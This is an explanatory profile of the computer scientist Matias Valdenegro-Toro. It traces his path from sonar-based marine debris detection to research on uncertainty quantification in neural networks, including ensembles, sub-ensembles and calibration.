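# Matias Valdenegro-Toro: from underwater sonar robotics to uncertainty research at Groningen

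## Career and collaborators, from Santiago to Groningen

Matias Valdenegro-Toro is a Chilean computer scientist who works on machine learning and robot perception. He is an assistant professor at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. His early research dealt with neural networks that recognize objects in sonar images, which underwater robots make from reflected sound. Since about 2018 he has moved toward uncertainty quantification, which adds an estimate of uncertainty to each of a model's predictions. In a 2021 paper on computer vision and in later studies of chatbots, he has argued that current models mostly lack these estimates or give poor ones.

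The fullest record of Valdenegro-Toro's career is his own *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (May 2023). University pages agree with its main dates and give the later ones.

### Confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. For example, a phone app might use one to name the bird in a photo. Developers show the program thousands of labeled photos rather than writing rules for telling a robin from a finch, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the answers mostly match the labels. For a new photo, the app computes a score for every species on its list, and the scores add up to one. People usually call the highest score, such as 0.9 for robin, the model's confidence.

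The app may report 0.9 without being right that often. It is calibrated if it is right about nine times in ten over all the photos where it reports 0.9, and overconfident if it is right only six times in ten. Calibration is different from accuracy, so an app that is right half the time and reports 0.5 is calibrated even though it is bad at identifying birds.

The app's uncertainty can also have different causes. The photo may be so blurred that the detail separating two species is missing, and more training photos would not help. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, which more data or a better model can reduce, arises when a sharp photo shows a species that was missing from the training photos. A user can't tell from a single score whether to retake the picture or collect more examples. When the species is not on its list, an ordinary app still has to spread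 its scores over the species that are. Valdenegro-Toro made a similar complaint about chatbots in an interview for IO+'s *Making travel plans with AI* (2026): "AI almost always gives you an answer, even when they don't know."

### Santiago and Sankt Augustin

Valdenegro-Toro studied at the Technological Metropolitan University in Santiago. He earned a bachelor's degree in engineering in 2007 and the professional title of computer engineer in August 2009, first in his class. (*About Me*, an older page on his personal site, dates both to 2007.) His thesis, supervised by Hector Pincheira, was on real-time procedural textures, which are surface patterns that a graphics program computes as it runs instead of loading from a stored picture.

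By then he had been working as a programmer for two years. Valdenegro-Toro lists a job building game engines in C# from August 2007, then software development for a large payment company, then a few months on a virtual reality system. In September 2010 he joined the University of Chile's Center for Mathematical Modeling as a project engineer, writing scientific software for its geomechanics laboratory, mostly for El Teniente, a division of the state copper company CODELCO. Over the same two years he lectured part-time at his old university on algorithms, distributed systems, parallel computing and optimization.

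He moved to Germany in 2012 for a master's in autonomous systems at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences in Sankt Augustin, which he finished in November 2014 with the top grade. From 2013 he also worked as a research assistant at the nearby Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems, first on recognizing traffic signs and then on his thesis. Paul Plöger, a professor at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, was one of his advisors and has been a co-author ever since.

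Valdenegro Toro (2015) published the thesis as *Fast Text Detection for Road Scenes* the year after his degree. The program it describes does not use a neural network. It first picks out image regions that might be letters, then measures the thickness of the strokes in each region and summarizes the measurements as a histogram. A simple classifier uses that histogram, plus two facts about the region's shape, to decide whether the region is a character. Because stroke thickness does not depend on the alphabet, he could train the classifier on one script and test it on another, and it still identified about 90% of character regions correctly. On his own images of the German Autobahn, the complete detector reached 65% precision (the share of its detections that really were text) and 72% recall (the share of the real text that it found).

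He knew that neural networks were already doing better on a harder benchmark of street photos, but objected that they needed a lot of computation. He remained concerned with speed on modest hardware for years. The thesis won first place and €4,000 from the association AFCEA Bonn in 2015. It also won a sponsors' prize that year for the best master's thesis in autonomous systems, according to Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences' *Awards for students and staff 2018 and before*. Valdenegro-Toro, Plöger and colleagues published a journal version, *Histograms of Stroke Widths for Multi-script Text Detection and Verification*, in 2016.

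### Edinburgh and Bremen

In December 2014 he became a Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellow in the Ocean Systems Lab at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, where David Lane was his doctoral advisor. The fellowship was part of Robocademy, a European Union network for training specialists in underwater robotics. *Results from the Robocademy ITN* (Valdenegro-Toro, De Lucas Alvarez and colleagues, 2019) describes a program of 13 fellows and 10 partner institutions that had produced 71 publications. Four fellows worked on autonomy, four on coping with currents and other disturbances, and five, including Valdenegro-Toro, on perception. His project was detecting marine debris in sonar images.

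The fellowship ended in November 2017. He defended his thesis, *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* (2019), in November 2018, and the University of Groningen's research portal dates the degree to 18 June 2019. He had moved to Bremen well before the defense. He was a guest researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) from May 2017, and a staff researcher in its Robotics Innovation Center from January 2018 to January 2022.

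Some of Valdenegro-Toro's ties from Robocademy lasted. Bilal Wehbe, who was at DFKI during the program, worked with him in 2021 and 2022 on docking underwater vehicles and training neural networks for sonar. In March 2025, the two released a collection of debris datasets with others. Valdenegro-Toro also supervised master's students at the University of Bremen with Frank Kirchner, and they published together on uncertainty in three-dimensional scans, a software library for robot perception, and detecting from video whether a person is speaking.

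Valdenegro-Toro's turn to uncertainty seems to have come from a Chilean connection, not from the sonar project. In November 2017 he spent two weeks with Sergio Hernández's group at the Universidad Católica del Maule. The following May, he and the group posted a paper on estimating predictive uncertainty by sampling many plausible settings of a network's weights. It is the earliest entry with "uncertainty" in its title in *Matias Valdenegro-Toro*, his publication list in the computer-science bibliography DBLP. Titles are a crude measure of his focus, but none of his six preprints from 2017 has the word, while eight of the eleven from 2024, up to early October, have it or its plural.

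### A small network for faces

*Real-time Convolutional Neural Networks for Emotion and Gender Classification* (Arriaga, Plöger and Valdenegro, 2017) still belongs to the earlier period. He wrote it with Plöger and Octavio Arriaga, then a master's student at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg, and they wanted a household robot to read faces quickly on its own hardware. Convolutional networks, the usual tool for images, slide small filters across the picture to pick up local patterns such as edges. Many of them end in "fully connected" layers, which link every input to every output and hold most of the weights (about 90% in VGG16, a standard network).

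The first design dropped those layers. Its final convolution makes one map per class, and the average of each map is the score for that class. The second design, mini-Xception, also splits each convolution into two steps to reduce computation. One filter per channel finds spatial patterns, and then 1×1 filters mix the channels. With D×D filters and N output channels, the computation falls to 1/N + 1/D² of the original, or about an eighth for 3×3 filters and 64 output channels.

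| | Weights | Gender accuracy | Emotion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier network | about 5 million | not given | 71% |
| First design | about 600,000 | 96% | 66% |
| mini-Xception | about 60,000 | 95% | 66% |
| People | – | not given | 65% ± 5 |

The gender figures come from a set of 460,723 photos labeled "woman" or "man", and the emotion figures from 35,887 small gray images with seven labels, such as "angry", "sad" and "neutral". Cutting the weights tenfold lowered accuracy by one percentage point on gender and left it unchanged on emotion. The full pipeline, including face detection, ran only 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier network, even though that network had about 80 times as many weights. The team installed the system on a Care-O-bot 3, a service robot they used in the RoboCup@Home competitions.

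Arriaga and colleagues call the emotion result human-level, which is true on this dataset, but people match its labels only about two times in three. This suggests that many of the images are ambiguous and that part of the error is aleatoric. The team also examined which pixels influenced the network's answers and found that it tended to label people with glasses "angry", apparently because dark frames resemble a frown. They attribute the gender classifier's bias toward Western faces to its training photos, which mostly showed Western actors, writers and cinematographers. The 2017 system had no check on whether its confidence dropped in such cases. Valdenegro-Toro returned to facial emotions in 2020 with Maryam Matin, using networks that estimate their uncertainty.

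### Groningen

He has been at Groningen's Bernoulli Institute since February 2022. *Assistant professorship for Dr Matias Valdenegro Toro* (2022), a notice from Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences congratulating its former student, described his research as aiming to improve AI safety in real-world environments. His CV gives the post as assistant professor for machine learning "with Education Profile", which suggests a job weighted toward teaching. His current staff page, University of Groningen's *M.A. (Matias) Valdenegro Toro, Dr*, gives his title as "Assistant Professor of Machine Learning" and lists several of his publications on predicting the side effects of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer.

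Most of his closest colleagues there share his interest in uncertainty. He studies brain–computer interfaces with Andreea Sburlea and Ivo de Jong, using models that interpret noisy electrical signals from the scalp, often from people whose signals were not in the training data. The profile page *Ivo De Jong* lists de Jong as a doctoral student at the same institute. De Jong organized a symposium on uncertainty in machine learning in June 2025, to which Valdenegro-Toro contributed. Marco Zullich has worked with him on neural networks that account for uncertainty in their inputs, and the two taught a week-long course at the European Summer School on AI in July 2023. Matthia Sabatelli teaches the master's course in deep learning with him, and they have published on matching documents across languages.

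Much of Valdenegro-Toro's research output comes from work with students. He lists sixteen master's theses that he supervised with Plöger at Bonn-Rhein-Sieg alone between 2018 and 2023, and several of them became papers. In 2023, Martino Pelucchi, one of his bachelor's students at Groningen, was first author on a study of ChatGPT's estimates of its own uncertainty.

### Teaching uncertainty, and teaching overfitting

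While still at DFKI, Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Teaching Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning through Use Cases*, complained that the subject hardly appeared in ordinary degree programs and drew up a graduate course to fill the gap. Its main exercise is small enough to run on a laptop. Students generate points from a sine curve between −π and π and add random noise that grows from left to right, with a standard deviation of about 0.006 at one end and 0.144 at the other. They then train five networks on the points. Each network has two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ², and training minimizes

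L = ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

where y is the true value. Nobody has to supply labels for the uncertainty. A network that outputs a large variance softens the penalty for its errors in the second term but pays for it in the first, so it does best when the variance matches the size of the errors it actually makes.

Students plot the two kinds of output separately. The variances show the aleatoric uncertainty and should grow toward the right as the noise increases. The disagreement among the five predictions shows the epistemic uncertainty. Next, students generate predictions outside the training range, out to −2π and 2π, where the five curves should diverge from each other and from the true sine, showing that the model is extrapolating. Valdenegro-Toro tells teachers to expect some confusion, since models sometimes give low uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs too.

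The plan included no classroom results. A course on the subject started at Groningen in 2022 with 40 students, in the bachelor's program rather than at graduate level.

That same year Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli (2022), in *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting*, took on a more basic topic. A model overfits when it does well on its training data but fails to carry over to new data. The standard check compares the loss, a measure of error, on the training set with the loss on a separate validation set:

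L_gap = L_val − L_train

A large gap between training and validation loss suggests overfitting, but there is no agreed threshold. The two lecturers think students go wrong partly because courses present overfitting as a yes-or-no condition when it is a matter of degree. In homework and exams, some students claimed that a model was overfitting because its training loss had reached zero, without looking at the validation loss. Others believed that 10,000 data points or a well-known architecture made overfitting impossible. Some proposed to fix it by changing the split between training and validation data from 80/20 to 70/30. The paper warns that manipulating the splits can become scientific misconduct.

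Valdenegro-Toro and Sabatelli's suggested exercises include testing one model on several test sets, such as handwritten digits from a standard collection and digits the students draw themselves, and shrinking the training set to watch the gap between training and test performance grow. They also provide a debugging checklist that starts with whether the loss suits the task. The advice is sensible, but the concept of overfitting remains a little unclear because they define it as a lack of generalization, then recommend teaching it separately from failure to generalize. They list the misconceptions in approximate order of frequency, without counts, and left a controlled test of the exercises for later.

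### LatinX in AI

Much of his unpaid work has been for LatinX in AI, a group that runs workshops for Latin American and Latino researchers alongside the big machine-learning conferences. He began in 2019 as visa chair for its workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest. In 2020 he advised two workshops and mentored participants, and in 2021 and 2022 he co-chaired three workshops of its computer-vision branch. He has given tutorials for the group on reviewing papers and on writing them with the reviewer in mind, and in 2022 he chaired the teaching committee of a program that helps members get computing time. He also mentored graduate-school applicants for Black in AI in 2018 and 2019.

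Three of his paper prizes come from these workshops. A 2020 paper with Arriaga on estimating how difficult an example is for a model won a graphics processor. The 2021 computer-vision paper won an honorary best-paper award at a workshop whose program committee he co-chaired, and a study of uncertainty with very little training data won a prize in December 2021. The main conferences have recognized him for his reviewing instead. NeurIPS and ICLR both did so in 2022, and the University of Groningen lists a best-reviewer prize from ICML in 2024.

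## Recognizing debris in sonar images

Valdenegro-Toro saw drink cans and tires on the bottom of Loch Earn during trips to the Scottish lake. He also photographed a sunken refrigerator and a shopping cart in Edinburgh's Union Canal on his way to the university. In *Deep Neural Networks for Marine Debris Detection in Sonar Images* he proposed that autonomous underwater vehicles, robots that swim without a pilot, should survey such debris and eventually collect it. His own work dealt only with recognizing it. He argued that neural networks, which learn from examples what to look for, recognize objects in sonar images better than the methods then in use, which either compared a new image with stored ones (template matching) or relied on features an engineer had chosen, such as the shape of an object's shadow. He concluded that "template matching or classic machine learning should not be used"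 to classify sonar images.

Most earlier research on recognizing objects underwater was about naval mines, which have simple shapes such as spheres and cylinders, don't deform, and cast predictable shadows. A plastic bottle, by contrast, may be crushed and is often too small to cast a shadow. Militaries also keep most mine images secret, and there was no public set of sonar images of debris, so Valdenegro-Toro had to make his own.

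### How the sonar forms an image

A forward-looking sonar sends out sound and records the echoes. Valdenegro-Toro used the ARIS Explorer 3000, which divides a view 30 degrees wide into 128 narrow beams. It works out an echo's direction from the beam and its distance from the delay. It produces up to 15 fan-shaped images a second, in which brighter pixels mean stronger echoes. A pixel covers 2.3 millimeters close up and almost 10 centimeters at the far end of the range.

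An object usually appears as a bright patch where sound bounced back, sometimes with a dark shadow behind it where no sound arrived. This makes everyday things hard to recognize. A bottle lying on its side shows only its edges. A standing beer bottle blends into the background, and only its long, bottle-shaped shadow reveals it. Objects with hollows reflect strongly from some angles and weakly from others, so a small turn can change the image a lot. Sonar images are also noisier than photographs.

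High-frequency sound shows fine detail, but water absorbs it quickly, and at the sharpest setting this sonar sees only about five meters. That limits how much seafloor a robot can cover. Valdenegro-Toro estimated the survey time as

T = A / (V × S)

where A is the area, V the vehicle's speed and S the width of the strip it sees. At two meters per second and a ten-meter strip, one square kilometer takes about 14 hours. He thought this was worthwhile near coasts, where studies had found an average of 153 pieces of debris per square kilometer, but not in the deep sea, where the average was about half a piece. His estimate that one battery charge would cover 2.4 to 9 square kilometers is a best case, since it leaves out the power for propulsion.

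### A water tank and about fifteen objects

He first tried the sonar on a small surface boat at the canal and a flooded quarry. Wind and waves rocked the boat, the beams interfered with one another, and the images were unusable. He then moved to a tank of about 3 by 2 by 4 meters at Heriot-Watt, dropped objects into it, and steered an underwater vehicle past them by remote control.

The resulting dataset has 2,069 images with 2,364 labeled objects in ten classes: bottle, can, chain, drink carton, hook, propeller, shampoo bottle, standing bottle, tire and valve. An eleventh class, background, is mostly the tank floor. The chain, hook, propeller, tire and valve served as distractors, objects a robot might encounter underwater that are not necessarily debris.

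There were only about ten pieces of debris and five distractors, so several classes consist of a single object. In the classification experiments, the hook in the test images is therefore the same hook as in the training images. The images can also be very similar. Valdenegro-Toro kept them at least five frames apart, but the vehicle moved only about three centimeters in the third of a second that five frames take.

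### Classification

The simplest task in the thesis is to name the object in a cutout of 96 by 96 pixels. The network takes the cutout and outputs a probability for each of the eleven classes. A template matcher instead stores labeled cutouts and gives the new one the class of the stored cutout it most resembles. Valdenegro-Toro tried two measures of resemblance. Cross-correlation, the usual choice in sonar work, compares the pattern of light and dark after adjusting for brightness and contrast. The other measure is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels:

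D = (1/n) Σ (I − T)²

where I is the new image, T the template and n the number of pixels.

| Method | Test accuracy | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Template matching, cross-correlation | 93.4% | 15.2 million |
| Template matching, squared differences | 98.4% | 15.2 million |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 93.2% | 7,900 |
| Linear support vector machine | 97.5% | 506,000 |
| ClassicNet (conventional network) | 99.2% | 903,000 |
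| TinyNet (his own compact design) | 99.6% | 3,200 |
| FireNet (adapted from SqueezeNet) | 99.7% | 4,000 |

The networks outperformed the other methods, but by varying margins. FireNet beat cross-correlation by about six percentage points and squared differences by only 1.3. A linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with flat boundaries computed directly from the pixel values, also came fairly close. None of the methods compared with the networks in this experiment used hand-designed features, so his argument that networks classify better than methods with such features rests on published results for mines and other targets, which come from different images and sensors.

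The case for networks is stronger on speed. On a Raspberry Pi 2, a cheap computer that draws about five watts, a version of TinyNet smaller than the one in the table classified a cutout in 37 milliseconds. Template matching took 1.2 seconds with squared differences and more than three seconds with cross-correlation. This smaller TinyNet was 98.8% accurate, about the same as the best template matcher, and took about a thirtieth of the time.

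Valdenegro-Toro also tested how many labeled images a network needs, because sonar datasets are small. ClassicNet reached about 40% accuracy with one training image per class and needed 30 to 50 per class to pass 90%. With 150 per class it reached 97.4%, compared with 96.9% for the support vector machine, which was better when there were few images. The compact networks, TinyNet and FireNet, had done best in the main comparison but averaged only 71% and 78% with 150 images per class. In these runs he did not use data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, although he had used it earlier. A robot builder with little data might therefore do better with the larger network or the support vector machine.

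Reusing what a network had already learned improved accuracy. He trained ClassicNet on six of the classes, then used its internal features to train a support vector machine on the other five. With one image per new class, accuracy was 71% to 76%, and with ten it was close to 90%. The comparison with 40% somewhat overstates the improvement, since picking among five classes is easier than among eleven.

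To test the effect of object size, he shrank the cutouts in steps from 96 to 16 pixels across. With the best training settings, ClassicNet stayed at about 98% throughout. With a simpler training procedure, it fell from 95% to 86%. TinyNet unexpectedly improved from 85% to 96% as the images got smaller, which he took as another sign that it needed more data. Shrinking a sharp image only partly simulates a small or distant object, which would also return a weaker and noisier echo.

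### Matching two patches

A robot that can tell whether two sonar patches show the same thing can follow an object from frame to frame or recognize a landmark it has passed before. Here the network takes two patches and outputs the probability that they match. Valdenegro-Toro built the pairs from his labeled cutouts and counted two patches as a match if they had the same class.

He compared his approach with four methods developed for photographs, including the widely used SIFT. These methods find distinctive points such as corners, describe the area around each with hand-designed features, and count how many points match. He scored every method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen matching pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-matching pair. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

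For this task he made one version of the data with test objects that did not appear in training. The best network scored 0.91 on it, a random forest 0.80, and the four photographic methods between 0.61 and 0.68. When training and test pairs shared objects, the random forest scored 0.98 and the network 0.94. Much of the forest's performance evidently depended on training with the same objects, while the network's score dropped only slightly when the objects were new. This is the best evidence in the thesis that a network can learn something about sonar images that applies to new objects, although every pair came from the same tank.

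The network was still far from reliable. On unseen objects, it rejected about 95% of non-matching pairs but recognized only 67% of matching ones. It also needed about 5,000 pairs of each kind to get near an AUC of 0.9, much more data than classification needed.

### Finding objects of any kind

Nobody can collect training images of everything people throw into the water. Valdenegro-Toro therefore called detection proposals the core problem of his thesis. A proposal is a box around something that looks like an object, whatever its class. He imagined a robot reporting an unfamiliar object to its operator, who would decide whether it was debris and so provide a new training example.

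The network moves a 96-by-96 window across the full image in steps of eight pixels and gives each position an "objectness" score from 0 to 1. The training targets come from intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. If a window covers 100 pixels, the hand-drawn box around an object covers 80, and they share 60, then together they cover 120 pixels and the IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. Valdenegro-Toro rounded values of at least 0.8 up to 1 and values of 0.2 or less down to 0, and trained the network to predict the resulting value from the image alone. The program then keeps the highest-scoring windows and removes near-duplicates.

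He compared this with template matching and with two established proposal methods for photographs, Selective Search and EdgeBoxes. Recall is the share of labeled objects for which at least one box reached an IoU of 0.5.

| Method | Recall | Boxes per image | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClassicNet | 96.1% | 80 | 12.4 |
| TinyNet | 95.4% | 100 | 3.1 |
| Template matching | 91.8% | 150 | 10.0 |
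| Selective Search | 95.2% | 2,000 | 5.4 |
| EdgeBoxes | 97.9% | 5,000 | 0.1 |

EdgeBoxes found slightly more objects than the networks and was by far the fastest, but it needed thousands of boxes, while the networks needed about a hundred or fewer. Most of the networks' boxes are still false alarms or duplicates that a second step must sort out, because the images contain little more than one labeled object each on average. The networks were also slow. TinyNet took about three seconds to process one image on a desktop processor, and a vehicle moving at the survey speed of two meters per second would travel about six meters in that time. The sonar's range is only about five meters at its sharpest setting, so the robot would have to slow down or leave gaps in its coverage.

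The boxes also fit rather loosely. When Valdenegro-Toro required an IoU of 0.8 instead of 0.5, ClassicNet's recall dropped to about 40%. Boxes this loose are accurate enough for a survey but may not be for guiding a robot arm to a bottle.

He tested the networks on objects missing from the training data: a wrench, a larger tire, a rotating platform, and a chain recorded by a group at the University of Girona. These objects generally got high scores, although ClassicNet scored them lower than familiar ones. TinyNet also responded strongly to the tank walls, which were not in the training data either, while ClassicNet responded only weakly. The results are encouraging, but he judged them by eye and had no labels for these images, so he could not calculate recall for new objects.

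### Reusing the data in Bremen

After he moved to Bremen, Valdenegro-Toro kept using the tank images and added new ones. With Deepak Singh he published *The Marine Debris Dataset for Forward-Looking Sonar Semantic Segmentation* (2021), which describes a set of 1,868 images with a class label for every pixel. Segmentation gives a robot an object's outline, not just a box around it. It is usually scored by mean intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the pixels the network assigns to each class match those a person labeled, averaged over the classes.

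Valdenegro-Toro, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Marine Debris Forward-Looking Sonar Datasets* that the best network they tested, a U-Net, reached a mean IoU of 74.8%. Part of the error may come from the labels, which an expert drew as polygons that don't follow an object's edge exactly. Small errors at the edge matter more for a bottle than for a large object. The networks also sometimes mistook background features or sonar artifacts for objects.

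Developers of sonar networks also had no good pretrained network to start from. People who work with photographs often take a network that has already learned from a million pictures and adjust it to their task. In *Pre-trained Models for Sonar Images* (2021), Valdenegro-Toro worked with A. Preciado-Grijalva and Bilal Wehbe on a sonar equivalent. They trained five kinds of network on a second dataset, which has 2,150 images in twelve classes. To make it, they had placed objects on an underwater turntable and rotated them in front of a fixed sonar, which gave a much fuller range of views than the tank images.

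The 2025 paper reports results for networks trained on turntable images and then adapted to tank images. The best, DenseNet121, scored 99.4% on the turntable images and 98.0% on the tank images. Mini-Xception, from the 2017 work on faces, scored 93.8% and 97.3%. None beat FireNet, which scored 99.7% after training directly on the tank images. Pre-training seems most useful when labeled images are scarce, as in the thesis experiment with one to ten images per class.

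Labels are expensive, so the group also tried self-supervised learning, in which a network practices on a puzzle that a program can make from unlabeled images. For this they used about 7,000 frames from a flooded quarry near Edinburgh. A surface vehicle had towed the sonar slowly over the bottom, and this time many of the images were usable. After practicing on the quarry frames, the networks provided features for classifying the tank objects:

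- Putting shuffled pieces of an image back in order led to 97.0% accuracy in the tank.
- Removing added noise led to 85.2%.
- Guessing how far an image had been rotated led to only 12.7%, barely better than chance.

A baseline support vector machine scored 95.7%, so only the first puzzle improved on it. Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues suggest that the rotation puzzle fell short because rotation is too ambiguous in images of the seafloor. But the network solved that puzzle 95% of the time, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The network may have relied on some regularity in how sonar images are formed, which would reveal the rotation without teaching it anything about objects.

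### From the tank to open water

How much the networks would help a robot in a real lake or harbor depends on how well they work in new surroundings. A natural bottom has rocks, plants and slopes where the tank had flat concrete. Debris there may be crushed, half buried or overgrown. In the thesis, Valdenegro-Toro expected his matching results to get worse on more realistic data, but thought more training data could easily compensate.

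The datasets released in 2025 don't test that prediction. The quarry is the only natural setting, and its frames have no labels, so researchers can't use them to count how many objects a network finds or misses without labeling them first. In the self-supervised experiments, the networks went from the quarry to the tank, the opposite of what a survey robot would have to do. The turntable results do involve a change of setting, but the networks adjusted to the tank using labeled images from it, and a robot arriving at a new harbor would have no labeled images of that harbor. About half of the objects were also the same on the turntable and in the tank.

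The 2025 paper warns that the datasets "likely do not fully generalize to real-world underwater environments" and calls for extensive checks before anyone uses them for another purpose. They also have only thousands of images, while collections of photographs have millions. The results support the claim that networks are a better tool than template matching for sonar images of this kind, especially on a small computer, but they don't yet show that a vehicle could use networks to survey debris. Testing the networks on a few hundred labeled frames from the quarry, with no quarry images in training, would be much more informative than improving the tank results by another percentage point.

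A classifier trained on images from the tank can only assign labels from its training set, which don't include "rock" or "shopping cart". Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues suggest using the datasets to study out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike anything in a model's training data.

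## The case that deployed models should report their uncertainty

In *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) argued that most of computer vision has the same trouble with unfamiliar objects as sonar. Ordinary networks often give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, and people or machines then act on those answers, sometimes in hospitals and cars. He concluded that vision applications "should use only methods producing calibrated epistemic uncertainty."

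This is a strict rule, because it asks for two things at once. The model has to know when an input is unlike its training data, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. A common measure of the second is the expected calibration error. To compute it, a developer sorts predictions into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

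where nᵢ is the number of predictions in group i and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 45 right, then makes 40 at 0.6 and gets 24 right. The first group is 15 points overconfident and the second is exactly calibrated, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09.

### A pancake, a pizza and sixteen applications

One of Valdenegro-Toro's examples is a photo of okonomiyaki, a savory Japanese pancake. He gave it to Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that outlines and names the objects in a picture. The network labeled the pancake a bowl with 73% confidence and a pizza with 78%. When he converted another food photo to grayscale, it labeled some plates "person" with 77% and 81% confidence.

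These mistakes can't show that the network is badly calibrated, since a calibrated model is still wrong on one in four of the answers it gives with 75% confidence. His definition of overconfidence doesn't help much either, because it covers almost every mistake. He suggests that any wrong answer with a confidence above 1/C can count as overconfident, where C is the number of classes, but when C scores add up to one, the highest is never below 1/C. He does add that the threshold varies with the task.

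To find out how developers deal with the problem, he compiled a table of 16 applications, including fruit-picking robots, pedestrian tracking and self-driving cars. Fifteen have "None" in the uncertainty column, among them the emotion classifier he had built with Arriaga and Plöger. A few of these output probabilities, such as a drone's estimated chance of a collision, but he notes that the probabilities are uncalibrated. The only application without "None" is a breast-cancer detector whose developers combined three networks to improve accuracy.

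He selected applications based on the popularity of their methods, public interest in the task and the involvement of people, and left out work tested mainly in simulation. The survey was not systematic, so it can't establish what share of vision applications lack uncertainty estimates. Some entries are research papers that introduced a method, not products in use. A second table, more useful for explaining the gap, lists nine variants of six popular vision methods, all modified to estimate uncertainty. For four of the six methods, at least one variant estimates epistemic uncertainty. Many developers could therefore have used an existing method.

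Valdenegro-Toro describes three mistakes. Most developers use no uncertainty method. Others choose one that estimates only the noise in the data, which helps little with unfamiliar inputs. The breast-cancer team had a suitable method but ignored the disagreement among its three networks, which a physician could have used to identify doubtful predictions.

### How an ensemble shows what a model has not learned

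To build an ensemble, a developer trains the same kind of network several times on the same data, starting from different random weights each time. All the copies learn to fit the training examples, so they tend to agree on similar inputs. Nothing in the training forces them to agree on very different inputs, and there their answers often diverge. For a new input x, the program averages the predictions and measures their spread:

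μ(x) = (1/M) Σ fᵢ(x)

σ²(x) = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ(x) − μ(x))²

Here M is the number of networks and fᵢ(x) is the prediction of network i. The average μ is the answer for the user, and a large variance σ² is a warning. With made-up scores for "robin" from five versions of a bird app, it might look like this:

| Photo | Five scores for "robin" | Average | Standard deviation (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo of a robin | 0.92, 0.90, 0.93, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
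| Blurred robin or finch | 0.52, 0.49, 0.50, 0.48, 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Species missing from training | 0.95, 0.10, 0.85, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The networks' average is the same for the last two photos, but they disagree with each other only on the photo of the missing species. Real cases are less clear-cut, and networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer.

### The cost, and his reply

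Valdenegro-Toro regards computation as the biggest barrier to using these methods. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Five copies of TinyNet, run in turn, would take about fifteen seconds to search a sonar image instead of three. The original experiments with ensembles found a clear improvement with five networks and little more beyond ten, according to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024).

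He had already proposed a cheaper version. Valdenegro-Toro (2019), in *Deep Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Image Classification*, copied only the last layers of a network. The work received some of its funding from a project on autonomous harbor cleaning, where a robot would need quick answers. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train one complete network.
2. Freeze its early layers, the "trunk", which turn the image into general features.
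3. Attach a new set of last layers with random weights, and train only those on the same data.
4. Repeat until there are enough sets, then average their predictions.

For each new image, the program runs the trunk once and each set of last layers once. If the trunk accounts for a share s of one network's computation, N sets run faster than N complete networks by a factor of

N / (s + N(1 − s))

With five sets and a trunk that does 80% of the work, the factor is 5 / (0.8 + 1), or about 2.8.

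In his tests on small photos of everyday objects, sub-ensembles needed 1.5 to 2.5 times less computation than full ensembles, and their error rate was about 2% higher. On photos of house numbers, they needed 5 to 15 times less. The 15-fold figure is somewhat misleading because it comes from copying only the final classification layers, and adding more of those copies hardly improved the quality of the probabilities. When he copied enough layers to get close to a full ensemble, the reduction was two to five times. He measured computation by counting arithmetic operations and left actual running times for later.

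He then tested whether the networks trained on house numbers could detect that photos of other objects were unlike their training data. The figures are AUC scores, where 0.5 again means guessing.

| Networks or sets of last layers | Sub-ensemble | Full ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.787 |
| 5 | 0.957 | 0.986 |
| 10 | 0.971 | 0.994 |
| 15 | 0.973 | 0.996 |

Going from one member to five made a large difference for both methods. Even with 15 sets, the sub-ensemble didn't match five complete networks, perhaps because all its sets depend on the same trunk and so miss whatever it misses. With one member, both methods amount to a single ordinary network, so the gap between 0.655 and 0.787 in the first row presumably comes from chance in training. That suggests some caution about small differences.

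Valdenegro-Toro reported the same savings in a later workshop version, *Sub-Ensembles for Fast Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2023). Other researchers have adapted the idea. The method in *Multi-Loss Sub-Ensembles for Accurate Classification with Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) trains each set of last layers with a different measure of error. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) describes sub-ensembles for a large model that estimates distances from a single photo.

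Full ensembles may also need less computation than they appear to. In *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, Xia and Bouganis (2023) compared a single larger network with a cascade, which runs one network first and another only when the first result is too close to the cutoff for declining to answer. Each system declined enough of its least certain cases that 5% of its remaining answers were wrong. The cascade answered a similar share of the images with less than 30% of the computation. A developer with enough computing power for a bigger network can therefore sometimes run an ensemble of smaller ones instead.

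### Unfamiliar data and cheaper routes

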